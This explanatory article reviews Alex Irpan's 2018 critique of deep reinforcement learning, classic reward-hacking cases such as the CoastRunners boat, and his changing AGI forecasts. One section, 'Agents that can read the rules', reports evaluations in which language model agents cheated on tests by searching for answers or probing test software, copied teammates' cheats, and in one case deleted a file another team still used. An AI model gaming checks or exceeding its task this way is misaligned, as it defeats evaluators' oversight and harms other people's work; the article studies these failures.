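# Alex Irpan on deep reinforcement learning, AGI timelines and AI safety

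## Why did Irpan say in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning did not work, and does it work now?

Alex Irpan is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. He worked on robot learning for eight years, starting at Google Brain, a former Google AI research group, and moved to DeepMind's AI safety team in July 2024. His Google Research page, *Alex Irpan*, includes the work behind GraspGAN, which mixed simulated and real images so that a robot arm needed up to 50 times fewer real-world samples to learn grasping. He also worked on Q-Transformer (2023), a reinforcement learning method built on the type of neural network behind language models. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists him as an author of AutoRT (2024), which used large pretrained models to direct groups of robots.

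Irpan (2018) published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a long criticism of the method he worked with every day, on his blog, Sorta Insightful, on February 14, 2018. He argued that the field's impressive demonstrations hid how slow, narrow and unreliable the method was, though he expected it to work eventually. Nearly nine years later, deep reinforcement learning works in one large setting, as a late stage in training language models that have already learned a great deal by other means. Much of his criticism still applies to systems trained from scratch.

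Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error. A program, the agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. In an Atari video game, the observation is the screen, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is the change in score. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In deep RL, the policy is a neural network. When training starts "from scratch", the network's weights are random, so its first actions are random, and it has to learn everything about the task from the rewards.

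### The complaints of 2018

Irpan opened with a remark he had once made on Facebook. Whenever someone asks him if RL can solve their problem, he tells them it can't, and he thinks he is right at least 70% of the time. That figure is a guess about his own advice, not a measurement of how often RL fails.

His first complaint was about sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a method needs to reach a given performance. His example was Rainbow DQN, a 2017 DeepMind system that combined several improvements to an earlier Atari player, DQN. The researchers trained a separate agent on each of 57 games, rescaled the scores so that human performance was 100%, and took the median. Rainbow passed 100% at about 18 million frames. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so that is 18,000,000 ÷ 60 = 300,000 seconds, or a little over 83 hours of play per game. Most people pick these games up in minutes.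 And this was the good result: the previous record holder needed 70 million frames, and the original DQN had not got there after 200 million. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the machine, since a person who sits down at an Atari game already knows what a ball or a ladder is. That prior knowledge turns out to matter a lot later in the story.)

Physical control looked no better. DeepMind used 64 workers for over 100 hours to train its "parkour" policies, which control simulated bodies running over obstacles. If each worker is one processor, as Irpan assumed, that is over 6,400 CPU hours.

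He also pointed out that other methods often beat deep RL. In 2012 a group controlled similar simulated robots by planning. At each moment their program used the physics simulator to work out what different actions would lead to, and chose accordingly, without any training. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning method that tries out many possible futures, easily outscored DQN on Atari. Irpan admitted that neither comparison is fair, because the planners had access to a perfect model of the world and the RL agents did not, but he replied that someone with a problem to solve doesn't care about fairness. That seems right where a good simulator exists.

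Irpan also pointed to poor generalisation. In a paper he co-wrote, the team trained an agent to play a two-player mathematical game against a perfect opponent. The agent played well against that opponent but worse against an imperfect one, which should have been easier to beat. Another group trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in five runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's "random" choices. Partners from the same run learned to chase and shoot each other, but this skill largely disappeared when the researchers paired agents from different runs.

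Irpan also complained that a reward function, the formula that scores behaviour, is hard to write without loopholes, and that training often settles into a local optimum, a poor behaviour that no small change improves.

Irpan's best-supported complaint is that deep reinforcement learning (RL) is unstable. He tested an algorithm on Pendulum, one of the simplest continuous control tasks, in which the agent sees three numbers and chooses how hard to twist a pendulum to balance it upright. The reward is shaped, meaning the agent gets partial credit for getting closer. He ran the same code with the same settings ten times, changing only the random seed. Seven runs worked and three didn't. Ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely (the 95% interval is roughly 7% to 65%), but he found the same pattern in published work, where about a quarter of runs on a harder task scored near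 zero. When an RL program fails, a researcher can't tell whether the code has a bug, the settings are wrong or the seed was unlucky. Irpan had expected to reproduce one published algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took him six.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) had studied this systematically in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They ran one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the averages was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), as if the groups came from two different algorithms. This shows that five seeds can give a misleading result, but not that they usually do. Irpan was careful to say in his summary that five seeds can produce a spurious difference if the runs are selected.

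That caution does not apply to their other results. Three published implementations of TRPO scored about 1,939, 834 and 205 on the same task with the same settings. On a hopping-robot task, PPO, another popular algorithm, scored 2,790 with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one. Multiplying every reward by a constant, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged, could determine whether a third algorithm learned anything.

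### When it did work

Irpan went through the known successes, such as the Go program AlphaGo and an early OpenAI bot for the video game Dota 2, and asked what they had in common. He came up with five properties that help:

- Experience is cheap and close to unlimited, as in a game that a computer can play against itself all night.
- Someone has simplified the problem. The Dota 2 bot played one character against the same character, and only the early game.
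- The agent can learn by self-play, competing against copies of itself.
- The reward is clean and hard to game, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- If the reward has to give partial credit, the feedback is rich and quick.

None of these is strictly required, he wrote, but the more the better.

He then applied the list to neural architecture search, in which Google researchers used RL to design neural networks. The agent proposes a design, the computer trains a network with that design, and the reward is the network's accuracy on held-out data. After 12,800 trained networks, the agent was producing designs as good as the best available, whereas other RL problems needed millions of examples. Irpan credited the reward, which measures exactly what the designers want and is rich, because it immediately reflects a rise in accuracy from 70% to 71%. He added that design choices probably affect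 accuracy almost independently, which makes it easier to work out which choice helped.

This case fits the rest of his list badly, which he didn't dwell on. Every sample required training a whole network, so experience was about as hard to generate as it gets, and there was no self-play. A good reward made up for both. The list is therefore more of a guide than a checklist, and he drew it up from successes he had picked using what he called very subjective criteria. A later case is a better test of the list.

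### What "yet" meant

The essay ends with ways deep RL might come to work. Faster hardware could make wasted samples matter less. Learned models of the world could let agents plan, and transfer from earlier tasks could give them a sensible starting point. Extra training signals or more varied environments might help, as might accepting local optima that beat the human baseline. In hindsight, Irpan's two most important suggestions were to use RL only for fine-tuning, after a faster method had done the initial learning, as the first AlphaGo had done, and to learn the reward function from human demonstrations or ratings instead of writing it by hand.

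In 2020 Chen Tessler, then at the Technion in Israel, replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had dealt with most of the problems Irpan described. He argued that they used fewer samples, learned from human preferences and escaped bad local optima more often. He said deep RL "works" if it no longer fails utterly on some random seeds, and he thought it had met that standard.

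Tessler's own examples make the claim look weaker. With the usual γ of 0.99, an agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. He showed that this value was best for one simulated robot but wrong for another. He also took an algorithm that had reportedly failed completely on a humanoid body, adjusted its settings slightly and got results close to the best published. The algorithm was therefore better than it had seemed, but readers of the earlier papers could not have told a bad method from a badly tuned one, which was Irpan's point.

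Other work from the same year supports Irpan on this point. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) used more than 250,000 experiments in five simulated environments to test which implementation choices matter. Results depended surprisingly heavily on the spread of actions an agent tries at the very start. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) found hand-engineered tricks that varied strongly from one codebase to the next. The need for so many experiments suggests that deep RL was not yet dependable. By 2020 experts could get it to work more often, but they still disagreed about why it worked.

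### Starting from a model that already knows things

The larger change was that, by January 2024, RL was being applied to models already trained in some other way, as Irpan had always expected in the long run. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and is then trained with RL. Looking back that month, Irpan called deep RL from scratch "insane", though useful for comparing methods.

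The early version was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This combines the two suggestions from 2018, fine-tuning and learned rewards. It is less clear how much the RL contributed. Irpan noted that fine-tuning on example instructions, with no RL, let a 1.5-billion-parameter model outperform an untuned one with 175 billion. In *late o1 thoughts*, Irpan (2024) attributed RLHF's success to a training penalty that keeps the model close to the earlier, supervised one, and to models having so far needed only shallow guidance. He agreed with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that RLHF is barely RL.

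DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, supplied a stronger case and published the details. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a model that had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) and applied RL directly, with no human-written solutions in between. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic the model writes 16 answers, and a simple program checks them. In mathematics a final answer that matches the reference earns 1 and any other earns 0, with a separate reward for correct formatting. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

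A = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward, ignoring formatting, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

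On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. When the model answered each problem 16 times and its most common answer was taken as final, it scored 86.7%.

Three of Irpan's five conditions hold. Experience is easy to generate, because a computer can produce and check answers around the clock. The problem is simplified, since DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness was hard to determine. The reward is hard to game, because Guo and colleagues refused to use learned reward models for reasoning after seeing that models under heavy training learn to exploit them. In a later stage, which did use a learned reward for helpfulness, they saw that reward rise while performance on programming problems fell, and they limited such rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps.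 *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that preference rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the reasoning solid.

The training lacks self-play and rich feedback. The model can write thousands of words and get a single score at the end. A network with random weights would produce gibberish, score zero every time and never learn, but a pretrained model succeeds often enough for RL to have something to reinforce. If it answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, its starting average on the examination, sixteen attempts will include at least one right answer about 93% of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true figure differs. Guo and colleagues offer much the same explanation, crediting the mathematics and code in the pretraining data for the model's ability to produce plausible candidate answers.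 They call their method "pure" RL, but in Irpan's terms it is the fine-tuning step he had hoped for.

DeepSeek's training is hard to describe as barely RL, though, because the penalty for drifting from the reference model was tiny and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. The approach also spread quickly. In December 2025, Karpathy called RL from automatically checkable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2018 Irpan had quoted Karpathy as saying that RL "must be forced to work". The new reasoning models still use large amounts of the older method, RLHF, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

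### Solved, bypassed and still there

One of Irpan's complaints, that deep RL had few practical uses, no longer applies. When he searched for uses in 2018, the best he could find were two Google projects, one on data centre power and one on automated network design. RL is now a standard part of how companies build language models.

RL still needs a great many samples. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, not counting pretraining. That is hundreds of times the 12,800 samples used in neural architecture search. This inefficiency became tolerable because samples got cheaper and pretraining provided a good enough starting point. DeepSeek put the cost of the R1-Zero run at $202,000 in rented computing time, again without pretraining. Pretraining also bypassed the exploration problem and much of the generalisation problem. A single language model can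 handle algebra, chemistry and code because its pretraining text covered all of them. The RL stage still improves mostly what it rewards, and Guo and colleagues found that their reasoning-focused training did little for general user preferences. Irpan was right that a good prior would make RL work, but he was looking for it in metalearning and dedicated transfer methods, and it came from training models to predict the next word. By 2024 he was reporting that such transfer techniques had fallen out of use.

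Rewards remain a problem wherever no program can check the answer. DeepSeek gave writing as an example and called RL at scale on such tasks an open challenge. Slow checking is also a problem. Software tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1, and the model improved little there over its predecessor. This is more an engineering problem than a fundamental one, and the company planned to fix it in later versions.

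Deep reinforcement learning is still unstable, but less so than in 2018. RLHF researchers told Irpan that almost any RL algorithm gives acceptable results if the preference data is good. Yet when DeepSeek compared its algorithm with PPO on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse with one setting at its default of 0.95, and nearly caught up when the team changed it to 1.0. This resembles what Henderson's group found. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length guide, still warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". That advice has become harder to follow, since running R1-Zero with ten seeds would cost about two million dollars.

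The old complaints lasted longest in robotics, Irpan's own field. Deep RL could work on real robots, but it needed a lot of data. In 2018, the same year as the essay, Irpan and his colleagues published QT-Opt, which learned to pick up unfamiliar objects with a 96% success rate after more than 580,000 real grasp attempts. A robot can't run faster than real time, and something has to put the objects back between attempts. In August 2024 Irpan wrote that RL had once given robot learning its highest success rates, but that imitation learning, in which the robot copies human demonstrations, had since replaced it in most of that work. Imitation is easier to debug and shows earlier signs of progress. A demonstration shows the robot what to do at every moment, while a reward only measures how well it did.

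His publication list mostly fits that account. BC-Z (2021) learned over 100 tasks from demonstrations and then succeeded about half the time on dozens of new ones. AW-Opt, also from 2021, started with demonstrations and improved on them with RL, and Q-Transformer also used RL. The usual argument for RL is that an imitator can't be expected to surpass its teacher. Irpan accepts this and still prefers RL for that reason, but in 2024 he didn't think RL was what robots needed, because they were nowhere near as good as the people they were copying.

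## What do the essay's reward-hacking examples show?

A reinforcement learning agent is trained to maximise a number called the reward, and someone has to write the function that calculates it. Irpan argued that writing a reward function is easy, but that it is hard to write one that leads to the behaviour the designer wants and that an agent can also learn from.

These two requirements are in tension. Suppose a robot arm has to stack one brick on another. A sparse reward, 1 for a finished stack and 0 for anything else, matches the goal exactly. But an arm moving at random will almost never stack two bricks, so nearly every attempt scores 0 and gives the agent nothing to learn from. A shaped reward also pays for progress, such as moving the hand towards the brick. This gives the agent feedback early on, but the reward it maximises no longer matches the goal exactly. According to Booth, Knox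 and colleagues, experts usually design such rewards by ad hoc trial and error.

DeepMind (2020) noted that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), which is higher when the hand is nearer the brick, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward on each move from s to s′. Over an episode these additions cancel, except for one term at the start and one at the end. With γ close to 1, an agent that travels in a circle returns to the Φ it started with and gets almost no extra reward. Neither the boat reward nor the brick reward below is potential-based.

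### Three documented cases

Irpan asks readers to cite the original papers for his examples, and the originals differ from his retelling in a few details.

The boat example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers there trained an agent on CoastRunners, a racing game in which players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route (Irpan calls them power-ups), not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

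Irpan was annoyed by the CoastRunners example at first because he thought it was obvious that RL does weird things with a bad reward. He changed his mind when he needed an example himself and found no better video. The point is less obvious than he thought, though. Elsewhere in the essay, he praises Atari games because the goal is always to maximise the score, so nobody has to worry about defining the reward. CoastRunners also came with a score, and OpenAI used it instead of writing its own reward, assuming it would be good enough.

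Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, worked on the brick problem itself, with a simulated arm and two Lego Duplo bricks. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. They tried four rewards:

- With 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise, the arm never learned the task.
- With an extra 0.25 for lifting the brick, it learned to grasp, but very slowly.
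- With a further 0.125 for getting the fingers to the brick, it learned to grasp much sooner and then got no further.
- With graded rewards on top, for closing the distance to the brick and then carrying it to the right place, it learned the whole task.

Each term added to the reward was another chance to make a mistake. In one version, the arm tipped the brick over instead of picking it up because the team had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, which Irpan identifies as the bottom face. That face is raised when the brick lies on its side, so tipping the brick earned the same reward as lifting it. In another version, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

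Irpan saw two ways to deal with reward hacking, going back to a sparse reward or tweaking the shaped one until it produces the intended behavior, and he called the tweaking "a very unfulfilling fight". Popov's team instead kept the plain reward of 1 or 0 and started each attempt somewhere along a successful run by an earlier controller, so the agent often began close to the finish. The agent then learned to stack within a million steps on every random seed, less than an hour's work for 16 simulated robots. As with pretrained language models, a good starting point made it possible to learn from the plain reward without shaping it.

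Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) describe the summariser in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They wanted readable summaries of news articles. The standard automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one. They started with a model that had learned to predict human summaries word by word, then trained it further with RL, using one version of ROUGE as the reward. Its score on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, rose from 38.30 to 41.16. Human raters then scored summaries of 100 articles for readability from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 6.76 to 4.18. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, trails off into "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but got a higher ROUGE score than the readable versions. ROUGE doesn't measure whether the words form a sentence, so fragments can earn points.

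Irpan wrote that this model had the highest ROUGE. That is true of two of the three ROUGE scores the team reported for this set of articles. On ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, another model beat it by 15.82 to 15.75. The team preferred this second model, which they had trained on ROUGE and ordinary word prediction at the same time. It scored lower on ROUGE-1 (39.87) but got the best readability rating, 7.04. Training on word prediction discouraged the model from producing text that no person would write, much as RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model does.

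### The stories he heard from colleagues

Irpan adds three anecdotes from other researchers, which he labels secondhand. He had not seen video of any of them but found them all plausible.

A friend of Irpan's was training a simulated arm to reach a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, and nothing held the table down. The arm hit the table hard enough to knock it over, and the target landed next to the arm. Another researcher rewarded a simulated hand for how far it drove in a nail, hoping it would use a hammer, but the hand punched the nail instead. After the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

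In the remaining story, a coworker was teaching an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode, and he hadn't set a penalty for it. The agent learned to end the episode as fast as it could, which can earn a higher total reward than staying in the room. Hypothetically, if each step subtracts 1, reaching the goal adds 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, an agent that stays in the room without finding the goal scores -100, while one that leaves after 5 steps scores -5.

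- Leaving after 3 steps totals −3.
- Wandering for 100 steps, with a 5% chance of reaching the goal at the very end, averages −100 + 0.05 × 50 = −97.5.
- Walking straight to the goal in 30 steps totals −30 + 50 = +20.

Early in training, the agent has only ever left or wandered, and leaving scores far better. Once it always leaves, it gets no practice at finding the goal. A penalty of 100 would lower the total for leaving from −3 to −103 and make wandering the better choice.

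If the goal reward is cut to 20, the perfect route totals −10. Leaving, which scores −3, is then the best policy, and further training won't change that.

### Hack or local optimum?

The two versions of the room would look identical on video, but Irpan would classify them differently. To him, "reward hacking" implies a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended, and he calls it the exception. Far more often, the intended behaviour would earn more, but the agent settles on something mediocre before finding it.

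His favourite example is a run on HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, whose reward is its forward speed. It ended up moving along on its back. He offers a best guess at how that happened:

1. Random movements showed that falling forward earned more than standing still.
2. Training reinforced this until the cheetah fell forward every time.
3. From there, one large burst of force produced a backflip, which earned a bit more.
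4. Training reinforced the backflip as well.
5. For a cheetah that always lands on its back, pushing itself along from there was probably easier to learn than getting up and running.

He had a similar failure on Reacher, where a two-part arm has to bring its tip to a target and the reward depends mainly on the distance between them. The random starting weights happened to produce extreme outputs, so the arm spun at full speed. To stop spinning, it needed several exploratory steps in a row that slowed it down, which never happened in that run.

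Irpan's definition of reward hacking seems to fit only some of his examples. The boat fits because circling earned more reward than racing. The brick example probably doesn't fit, because in the reward that Popov's team published, the lifting term gives at most 0.25 per step, or 37.5 per attempt, while policies that stack reliably average more than 100. Unless the faulty version used very different values, tipping the brick was a local optimum created by a badly written term. The summariser is also a doubtful fit. A word-for-word copy of the human summary would have earned the maximum score, so the broken text was only the best-scoring answer that training had found.

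The line is blurry, then, but I would not expect anyone to drop it, because the two failures respond differently to better training.

The simulated cheetah runs on its back because the search failed to find a better solution, and more exploration or a better starting point might get it onto its feet. The boat circles because its reward favors circling, so a better search would only make it circle more efficiently.

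### The paperclip remark

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment in which a superhuman AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Irpan wrote that he was sick of such stories because they imagine a superhuman, misaligned AGI to illustrate a problem that ordinary systems already show all the time.

Irpan is right about objectives. The boat and the summariser show that a system can raise its score while getting worse at its task, without malice or much intelligence. They also show that capable researchers don't always foresee this, and that they can't detect it from the score alone, since the score keeps rising. The 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* generalises the problem. It calls two reward functions unhackable if raising the expected total of one never lowers that of the other. Across all policies, including those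 that choose partly at random, this holds only if one of the rewards is constant, and a system can't learn anything from a constant reward. This is a worst-case result, meaning that some policy exploits the gap between the rewards, but training may never find it. Useful unhackable pairs also exist for narrower sets of policies.

In the paperclip story, the AI also understands what people meant, acts in the wider world and can stop anyone from correcting it. The CoastRunners example can't test these claims. The agent's reward included no information about there being a race to finish, and its developers could watch the video and change the setup. The examples from 2018 also leave open whether understanding would solve the problem. It might, because people can tell a capable system what they want. But it might not help, because training strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not the system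 could describe the intended goal.

### Agents that can read the rules

Researchers can test part of this with language model agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with written rules about what was in scope. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model tested tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. The rates for the five models ran from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to the Chinese news writer 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*. In some runs, a model considered in its chain of thought whether a step would be cheating and then took the step.

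So understanding a rule isn't enough to make a model follow it. AISI doesn't infer an intent to deceive, though, because the models often described what they had done as allowed, possibly through misunderstanding. More capable models also weren't clearly more or less likely to cheat, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train their models.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan found a much wider spread with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The uncertainty is large (Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between models mean little, but noise can't explain a gap of 62 points.

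The cheating in the AISI and Gray Swan tests is only partly the same phenomenon as the boat's circling. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) defines reward hacking in agents as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and the boat fits that definition well enough. But the boat agent learned to circle because circling earned reward in the same game. AISI and Gray Swan tested finished models, so the cheating had to come from earlier training or from something in the task itself.

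Agents sometimes cheat just because they have seen another agent do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on teams of agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

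Some of the cases Gray Swan counts don't involve fooling a score. In one that Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That looks more like carelessness than like what the boat did.

Faisal also reports that, in Anthropic research from August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The boat agent could not have provided such evidence, because it could only play CoastRunners.

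## How have his AGI forecasts changed, and do his reasons support the numbers?

Irpan already expected AGI when he complained about paperclip stories in 2018. By his own account, he had forecast dates for it in 2015, and he has since published two revisions. Each revision brought the early dates closer but kept the last one, 90% by 2070. His reasons for expecting AGI sooner are mostly good, but they don't lead to the particular years he chose, and his latest numbers don't fit well with the argument he gave for them.

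In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do nearly all economically valuable work (95% or more) at least as well as people. He preferred this definition because it focuses on what would change society most and doesn't specify how AGI is built.

| Forecast made in | 10% by | 25% by | 50% by | 90% by | Share of progress from computing power |
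|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | – | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| August 2020 | 2035 | – | 2045 | 2070 | 65% |
| January 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 80% |

The last column is his guess at the share of progress towards AGI that comes from more computing power, with the rest coming from better ideas. The 2015 row comes from the 2020 post, where he looked back on his 2015 forecast.

His posts on changing jobs (August 2024), OpenAI's o1 model (December 2024), and the blog's tenth and eleventh anniversaries give no new probability of AGI by a given date. In the most recent, Irpan (2026) wrote that AI keeps doing more concerning things "without obvious signs of slowing down". This doesn't suggest that he now expects AGI later, but it isn't a forecast, so the 2024 numbers are the ones to test.

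### What counts as 95% of work?

One reader of the 2020 post pointed out that two centuries ago most valuable work was farming, and that machines now do more than 95% of it. By that measure, the world passed the threshold long ago. The reader suggested alternatives such as 95% unemployment, 95% of GDP going on computing, or computers doing 95% of the jobs people do today. All are hard to measure. Jobs change as machines take over parts of them, and cheap computers could do most of the work while accounting for little of the spending.

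In 2024 Irpan clarified that AI would count as AGI if it could do either all the work of 95% of people or 95% of everyone's work. He did not specify which year's work to count. His original wording works better for the farming example because it is about what a system can do, not how much of the work it is doing. A combine harvester would not qualify, since it can't do other jobs such as accounting. Under the original wording, AGI could also exist for some time before it affected employment figures.

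### Why the dates moved in 2020

Irpan changed his forecast partly because machine learning had surprised him more often than he thought it should have, in both directions. Unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, had improved much faster than he expected and deep RL a little faster, while transfer between tasks had improved more slowly. He therefore widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. He also thought it was absurd that the old forecast put 40 percentage points of probability in the five years after 2045 and another 40 over the next twenty.

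More uncertainty should move the early date earlier and the late date later, but Irpan moved only the early one. In the same post, he called AGI a long-tailed event that might never be viable, yet he gave only a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2070 or never.

He also decided that he had failed to account for better tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had suggested that when researchers see how hard things are with their current tools, they project that difficulty forward and conclude that AGI is out of reach. Irpan thought he had made this mistake. His own field was a good counterexample. Robots that work from camera images depend on computer vision, and vision researchers had replaced hand-designed image features with neural networks that learn their own, which led to many of the promising results in robot learning. Small improvements also multiply, so ten separate gains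 of 1.26 times each come to roughly a tenfold gain without any single breakthrough.

The post's most substantial argument is about labels, which Irpan had expected to hold the field back. Labelling ten times as much data takes roughly ten times as many people, whereas training a model ten times larger does not. Researchers disagreed about how much data a larger model needs. Irpan read Hestness and colleagues (2017) as implying that an image classifier ten times larger would need about 56 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), who studied language models with a fixed computing budget, estimated that data should grow only as model size to the power 0.74. Irpan gave the range as 4 to 50 times, although 10^0.74 is about 5.5. Even the low end would require a lot of labelling.

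GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, offered a way around the problem because it learned from web text that nobody had checked sentence by sentence. If messy, unlabelled data was good enough, one reason for expecting AGI late had become much weaker. Irpan still said that unsupervised learning was "100% not" good enough yet, though closer than he had expected.

Irpan had already changed his AGI forecast before people started experimenting with GPT-3, but its results prompted him to explain why. Its breadth impressed him, especially its ability to write code. He guessed that demonstrations five times better would make a critical difference to routine programming. He did not think GPT-3 alone justified a radical change in his forecast.

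Irpan's remaining reason was computing power, whose share of progress he raised from 50% to 65%. He argued that this shortens timelines because ideas depend on the size of the research community, while worldwide consumer demand pays for faster hardware. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, and he saw no good reason to be confident that another hundredfold increase would make no qualitative difference.

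The percentages are hard to take literally. Irpan called the split a "horrid simplification", because new ideas make better use of hardware and more hardware lets people try more ideas. Another reader asked how he could give computing power 65% of the credit but AGI only a 10% chance by 2035, when by then a dollar might buy 20 to 100 times as much computing and training budgets could grow a thousandfold. It's a fair question, but you can't get a date from that growth without estimating how much computing AGI needs. Irpan had no such estimate, and he disliked arguments that derive one from the human brain.

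### Trying to say no

The 2020 post also contains an exercise that Irpan called "Trying Hard To Say No". He asked anyone who thought AGI was far away to assume it was near, write down the most plausible story of how it arrived, and see how hard the story was to reject.

In his own story, a company builds an app on a model at least as large as GPT-3, and the app makes its users far more productive. Businesses pay for it, and the company spends the money on hardware and uses its spare capacity to train larger models. These learn from text, images and audio together, and useful abilities keep emerging as the models grow. Researchers in different fields converge on the few methods that work at that size, so their discoveries spread faster. He concluded that too much had to go right for this to be likely. He thought the weakest point was that unsupervised learning might be much harder outside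 language.

In January 2024 Irpan wrote that everything he had thought unlikely had come true. ChatGPT had gone viral and attracted competitors, investors were putting billions into chips and staff, the field had settled on transformer neural networks, and the leading models could handle images.

"Everything" is a slight overstatement. The app in his story was a huge productivity multiplier that earned a net profit, but he admitted that ChatGPT was not a huge productivity booster. He guessed that most AI services could be profitable but were running at a loss to grow. Investors were willing to pay for the next round of training before the profits arrived, so the loop required fewer conditions than he had assumed.

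Irpan was wrong about how hard it would be to get language models to follow a user's intent. In 2020 he wrote that GPT-3 was only a next-word predictor with no notion of intent or agency, and that changing its training objective to add them would be much harder than it sounded. But nobody had to change the objective. Developers kept training models to predict the next word, but on examples of instructions and good responses, and the models learned to act as if they were following the user's intent. Irpan decided that this was close enough to actually following it. He concluded that he had been right that something important happened at scale, but wrong about how many ideas it would take to exploit it. This error had made his forecast too slow, and it helps explain why he raised computing power's share again, to 80%.

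He then repeated the exercise, taking the commercial loop for granted and asking what might make scaling fail. He assumed hardware would keep improving, because he didn't know enough about it to say otherwise, and concentrated on data. Developers were already trying to train on everything on the Internet, so he suggested that models could generate their own training data, as game-playing agents do in self-play. He knew from OpenAI's earlier work that self-play had achieved little outside game-like settings with a true measure of success and quick resets. He still expected something like it to work for language models, though he was unsure how soon.

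That prediction has held up where his own conditions are met. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from its own answers, which a program could check, but DeepSeek still regarded RL at scale as an open challenge for tasks without such a check.

The o1 model, which uses more computing power on each question by writing out long reasoning before it answers, gave Irpan another reason to think that scaling could go further. He compared this with research on the board game Hex, in which about fifteen times as much computing during play could make up for a tenfold cut in training. Because training takes so much more computing than a single move, this trade-off is very favourable. He warned that board games are the ideal case and that the trade-off for messier problems was probably worse by several orders of magnitude, but he thought anyone who believes in scaling should be checking it.

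### The bears

People who read drafts of the 2024 post kept giving Irpan reasons why progress would stall, and each person had a different one. He called these reasons the bears. The one bull was the view that researchers will work out how to scale models and that scaled-up models will solve the other hard problems.

One bearish argument Irpan considered was that AI-written junk is polluting the Internet and will spoil future training data. He thought this mattered in the short term, but would stop mattering once filtered model output was good enough to train on. He had already made the same assumption about self-play, so if it is wrong, both his answer to this argument and his main route to AGI fail.

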